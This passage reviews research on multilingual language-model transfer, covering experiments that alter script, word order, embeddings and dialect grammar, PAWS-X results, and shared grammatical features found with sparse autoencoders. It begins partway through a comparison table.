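|---|---|---|
| New script | Uif bdups qsbjtfe uif ejsfdups | Every character (here, each letter moves one place along the alphabet) |
| Reversed order | director the praised actor the | Word order, by a simple rule |
| Random order | praised the director the actor | Word order, without any rule |
| Order of another language | the actor the director praised | Word order, here with the verb last as in Japanese |
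| Shuffled vocabulary | The actor praised the director | The internal representation that the model looks up for each word |

None of these copies has case marking. In the verb-last copy, only word order shows who praised whom, whereas real Japanese also marks the roles with particles. The copies isolate the effect of word order, but they can't show how well a model learns a language that relies less on word order.

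German allows a partial check because its feminine article "die" is the same for subjects and objects. Most readers would take "Die Regisseurin lobte die Schauspielerin" to mean that the director praised the actress. A model that handles such sentences well but fails on "Den Regisseur lobte der Schauspieler" ("The actor praised the director") probably has trouble with case rather than with German in general.

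### A new script for English

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia, so that it shared no characters with any other language. They pretrained bilingual BERT models on English or Fake-English together with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They fine-tuned each model on natural language inference in its version of English, then tested it on XNLI in the other language. For other models, they scrambled the word order of both languages during pretraining.

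| Test language | English | Fake-English | Fake-English, scrambled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Removing all shared word pieces lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. K and colleagues therefore rejected Pires and colleagues' suggestion that multilingual BERT transfers between languages because they share word pieces. The experiment also changed the script while keeping the amount of text constant, which was not possible in the HAT study's comparison of scripts.

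Scrambling lowered scores by 8 to 17 points, and the paper concludes that similar word order is important for transfer. But scrambling both languages also obscures the grammar of each, which can harm the model's performance even without a change of language, as it did in the English experiment by Sinha, Jia and colleagues. The results for Hindi are also hard to explain by similarity alone. Hindi's score fell twice as much as Spanish's, even though Hindi puts the verb last and so had less word order in common with English.

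K and colleagues also tested whether word frequencies are enough for transfer. They replaced the Spanish, Hindi or Russian pretraining text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies. Accuracy fell to 34–36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

### Reversed word order

Reversing a sentence is a cleaner change than scrambling it, because the new order is perfectly regular. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) pretrained a very small BERT on an easy-to-read English New Testament and a copy of it with a separate vocabulary. They then measured how often the model's internal representation of an English word or sentence was closest to that of its counterpart in the copy. The average success rate was 0.70 when both versions had the same word order and 0.01 when the copy was reversed. The model predicted missing words about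 equally well in both cases, so it had learned the reversed language but not connected it to English.

Dufter and Schütze suspect that the cause is how BERT represents positions. It numbers them from the start of the text, so reversing a sentence moves its first word to position 6 if the sentence has six words and to position 20 if it has twenty. The model therefore has no fixed pairing of positions to learn. Many newer models, including Llama, encode the distances between words instead, and reversal might harm them less.

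In a larger experiment, Dufter and Schütze pretrained BERT on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text and fine-tuned it on English inference. When they reversed the word order of the German text, accuracy on German XNLI fell from 57% to 41%, so the model kept only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy on Hindi, which they left unchanged, stayed at about 45%.

### Changing script and word order together

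Altered text may also be harder in itself, even for a model trained on it. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, separated this difficulty from a failure of transfer. They altered English, French, Hindi and Arabic in four ways and pretrained a model on each language together with its altered copy. They then fine-tuned the model on a task in either the original or the altered language, and tested it on the altered one both times. The difference between the two scores is the loss due to imperfect transfer:

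| Alteration | Inference (accuracy) | Finding names (F1) | Labelling parts of speech (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Order of another language | −0.9 | −14.6 | −4.4 |
| Random order | −3.6 | −26.3 | −11.2 |
| Reversed order | −10.2 | −49.1 | −30.2 |

(Losses in points, averaged over the four languages.)

Random order does less harm than reversed order, possibly because a model can learn nothing from random order and so relies on the words, which are the same in both languages. A model given reversed text would instead learn an order that conflicts with the original.

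The inference losses were evidently small because the task depends little on word order. A model pretrained only on the original language lost just 1.1 points when the test sentences followed another language's order, which it had never seen. The bilingual model lost almost the same amount. Finding names and labelling parts of speech depend more on the neighbouring words, and the losses on those tasks were much larger.

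Changes that do little harm separately can do serious harm together. For English natural language inference, Deshpande and colleagues report a loss of 2 points from a new script, 3 from reversed word order and 19 from both. When the two languages share words, the model can use them to match the languages. A new script removes those shared words, and reversing the order then makes matching much harder. The combination did less harm when the word order came from another real language. Adding a new script then increased the loss by 3 points on inference, 6 on named-entity recognition and 1 on part-of-speech tagging.

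These results seem to conflict with those of K and colleagues, who found that shared word pieces hardly matter even for real languages with different word orders. This is probably because the experiments removed different amounts of overlap. Russian and Hindi share little with English except items such as numbers and links, so the switch to Fake-English removed almost none of it. Spanish shares more, and it lost the most of the three. An altered copy of English in the original script shares every word piece with English, so changing its script removes far more overlap.

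Deshpande and colleagues also measured how often a word's representation was closest to that of its counterpart in the new script. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.94 with transfer on natural language inference. They recommend training models to align words directly, for example with bilingual dictionaries. However, the correlation is based on only a few kinds of altered language and doesn't establish that better alignment would cause better transfer.

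### Learning a new vocabulary

*Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) examined which changes an existing English model can recover from. The study altered GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the altered training data and tested it on similarly altered items. RoBERTa had labelled examples in the altered language, unlike the models in the zero-shot experiments. In some runs, it first continued pretraining on 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text.

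The most drastic change was to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens. The researchers either shuffled them, so that each token received another token's numbers, or replaced them with random ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and the score on CoLA, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation with the right answers, so 0 means no relation. The figure after each arrow is the result with the extra pretraining.

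| Change | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% → 88% | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Japanese word order | 86% → 86% | 0.21 → 0.47 |
| Reversed order | 85% → 86% | 0.01 → 0.35 |
| Random order | 82% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.22 |
| Random embeddings | 53% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.06 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can largely adapt to a new word order but not to a new vocabulary. This is clearly true on MNLI, but the random-order row shows that MNLI is a weak test of syntax. RoBERTa still got 82% right with the words in random order, so a regular new order could hardly have lowered its score much. On CoLA, which tests only grammar, Japanese word order removed almost two thirds of the score, and extra pretraining recovered most of the loss.

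A sentence in CoLA may be ungrammatical because its words are in the wrong order, and rearranging them can hide or change the mistake. Some of the drop may therefore come from items that no longer have a clear answer.

Wu and colleagues combined random embeddings with French and Dutch tokenisers, which split English words badly, and report that tokeniser quality made no further difference. However, their detailed scores show that the foreign tokenisers did better without extra pretraining. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 67% with the French tokeniser and 68% with the Dutch one, compared with 53% with its own. On a test of sentence similarity, its correlation with human ratings was 0.77 with the Dutch tokeniser and 0.06 with its own, possibly because the Dutch tokeniser cuts English into short pieces that appear often enough for the model to learn something about each one. After extra pretraining,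 the differences mostly disappeared.

### The amount and kind of training text

The models in *When is BERT Multilingual?* learned a completely new script with almost no loss, while RoBERTa never fully recovered from new embeddings. One likely reason is the amount of training text. The bilingual models were trained on about 100 million tokens in each language from the start, while RoBERTa was trained on 15 million after it had already learned English. A shortage of training text may therefore explain much of the apparent vocabulary problem. *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) also finds that multilingual BERT needs a large enough training set for transfer.

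But the kind of text matters too. The New Testament used by Dufter and Schütze has only 228,000 words, and the model still connected its two languages well because both contained the same sentences. When they gave each language a different half of the book, the matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. Halving the text may explain some of the drop, although they trained twice as long to compensate.

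Deshpande and colleagues kept the amount of text constant and varied its source. Transfer was best when both languages had the same sentences and worst when one had Wikipedia articles and the other had general web pages. When both had Wikipedia articles but different sentences, the transfer loss on named-entity recognition was 17 points smaller than with the mixed sources. Real languages with little digital text often have a narrow range of sources, such as religious texts, so transfer to them may suffer from both the shortage of text and the mismatch in sources.

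All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, because most of the alterations require new pretraining. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their magnitude.

### English dialects

Dialects are a middle case, since two dialects can differ in grammar but share a script and most of their words. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held et al., 2022) provides 189 rules that rewrite Standard American English using grammatical features of 50 other varieties. The features come from eWAVE, a catalogue compiled by linguists. A rule always applies if its feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% if it is rare.

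Some rules make small changes, such as "He speak English" for "He speaks English". Others change how a sentence shows who did what to whom. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive with "give", and its rule would turn "The director was praised by the actor" into "The director give the actor praise". To a reader who knows only standard English, this looks as if the director praised the actor. A model that applies standard grammar would make the same mistake, which is the one a role swap tests for.

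Ziems and colleagues tested models on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, and rewrote only the questions. The table gives RoBERTa's word overlap with the correct answers (F1) after training on standard questions or on questions rewritten in the same dialect:

| Dialect of the test questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | – |
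| Chicano | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 80.2 |

Training on the dialect recovered most of the losses, so the rewritten questions must still have contained what the model needed to answer them. The errors probably came from unfamiliar grammar. Omitted prepositions and relative clauses with "one" may explain much of the large drop for Singapore English. An error could also spread to later questions in the same conversation.

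A mismatch between dialect questions and standard passages can't be the only cause. Ziems and colleagues also tested models that turn a question into a database query, a task with no passage to read. The largest T5 model produced the exact query for 71.7% of the standard questions, 62.9% of the Indian English ones and 60.7% of the Singapore English ones.

Rewriting by rule raises the same doubt as other automatic rewrites, but here native speakers checked the output. They judged individual rules to be accurate at least 81% of the time. However, a question can undergo several changes, and only 66.1% of the rewritten Indian English questions were fully acceptable. After speakers corrected them, RoBERTa scored 77.7, which reduced its apparent loss from its standard score by more than a quarter, from 5.7 points to 4.1. The largest drop in the table, for Singapore English, is also the least checked,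 because that dialect was not among the ten whose speakers took part.

### Word swaps in seven languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined a change of language with a test of sentence structure. Professionals translated 23,659 sentence pairs from PAWS, the English test built by swapping words, into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one English pair, Derek must become a vampire attacker to defeat Slovak in one sentence and defeat a vampire assassin to become Slovak in the other. The two sentences share most of their words but mean different things.

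Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned only on English pairs, scored as follows:

| English | Spanish | French | German | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 70.5% |

Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 55%. The model scored about 38 points higher than that in English but only about 16 points higher in Japanese.

Several explanations fit the ranking of the languages. Word order could be one, since Chinese usually has the same basic order as English and scores a little higher than Japanese and Korean, which put the verb last. But all three also differ from English in their scripts, in how they form words, and in how the tokeniser splits those words.

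As with XNLI, translating the sentences in each pair separately reduced their word overlap. In the German version of the example, one sentence has "Slovak" and the other has "Slowake". This mismatch may help a model reject a false paraphrase for the wrong reason. In a true paraphrase, it would make the two sentences look more different than they are.

Machine-translating the Japanese pairs into English raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 75.3%. The model should have scored about 93.5% if the translations had preserved the English pairs perfectly. Much of the remaining loss must come from the human translation, the machine translation or both, so the 23-point gap between English and Japanese does not measure only the model's ability in Japanese.

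Adding machine-translated training pairs in all six languages raised the Japanese score to 83.1%, the lowest score of any language. This model labelled only 61.7% of the items correctly in all seven languages. It must therefore have labelled at least a fifth of the items correctly in Japanese but incorrectly in some other language.

PAWS-X relies on human translation, which limits it to a few languages. MultiBLiMP, a test set from 2025, covers 101 by using a simpler task. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in agreement, like "The actors praise the director" and "The actors praises the director", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. It can do this without identifying who praised whom, so the test measures a narrower kind of grammatical knowledge. Scores are also harder to compare between languages, because the sentences in different languages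 are not translations of one another.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

Test scores don't show whether a model represents grammar separately for each language or shares some internal representations across all of them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared representations in two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English text, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages.

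The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. It approximates the activations x at a given word as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where b is a constant, each v is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. For any one word, most of the strengths are zero. Single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things.

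Next, they trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, from the activations in the middle layer. They used a separate classifier for each property in each language and estimated which 32 features most influenced its decisions. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models for most properties, so it may not require a balanced mix of training languages.

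To test whether the shared features mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed from the activations every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. The classifiers' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Some of these features might be shared by only two languages with similar words, such as Spanish and French, so the stronger evidence is that removing just the most widely shared quarter reduced accuracy to 64%.

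The classifiers may have partly detected sentence length rather than grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues added up the activations of all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences could produce larger totals, and they are also more likely to contain a plural or a past tense. But sentence length would affect every property in much the same way, whereas the features for different properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average.

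A third experiment changed Llama's output by setting one feature to an unusually high or low value while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. For example, activating a plural feature could make the model produce plural verbs in different languages. The researchers then ran the finished translation through the model without any intervention and checked whether the classifier's prediction had changed, so a change counted only if the text itself was different.

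A single feature was often enough to change the intended property, usually without changing the others, but for some properties one feature was often too weak. The method also needed values beyond those that occur naturally and adjustments for each property and language, and it sometimes produced nonsense. The results show that shared features can influence what the model writes, but not how much the model relies on them in ordinary translation.

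### Why shared features don't make performance equal

A model can use the same plural feature in English and Telugu and still do much worse in Telugu, because it first has to recognise that a Telugu word is plural. This step depends on the vocabulary, the tokeniser and the amount of Telugu training text. If a plural ending was rare in that text, words with that ending may not activate the feature at all.

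Writing requires further knowledge specific to the language, because a model that represents a noun as plural still has to produce the right ending. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on the classifiers had little effect on the model's translations. They suggest that representing a grammatical concept and generating it are partly separate abilities.

Languages also divide up grammar differently. Finnish has many more cases than German, and nouns with the same meaning can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. A feature shaped mainly by English may fit these distinctions badly, and sharing it could impose an English pattern on another language and cause errors that a separate feature would avoid.

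The reordered German sentence requires several of these steps. A feature for "direct object" that works in many languages helps only if the model has learned that "den" before "Regisseur" should activate it. The model must then give that information more weight than the English habit of treating the first person mentioned as the one who acts.
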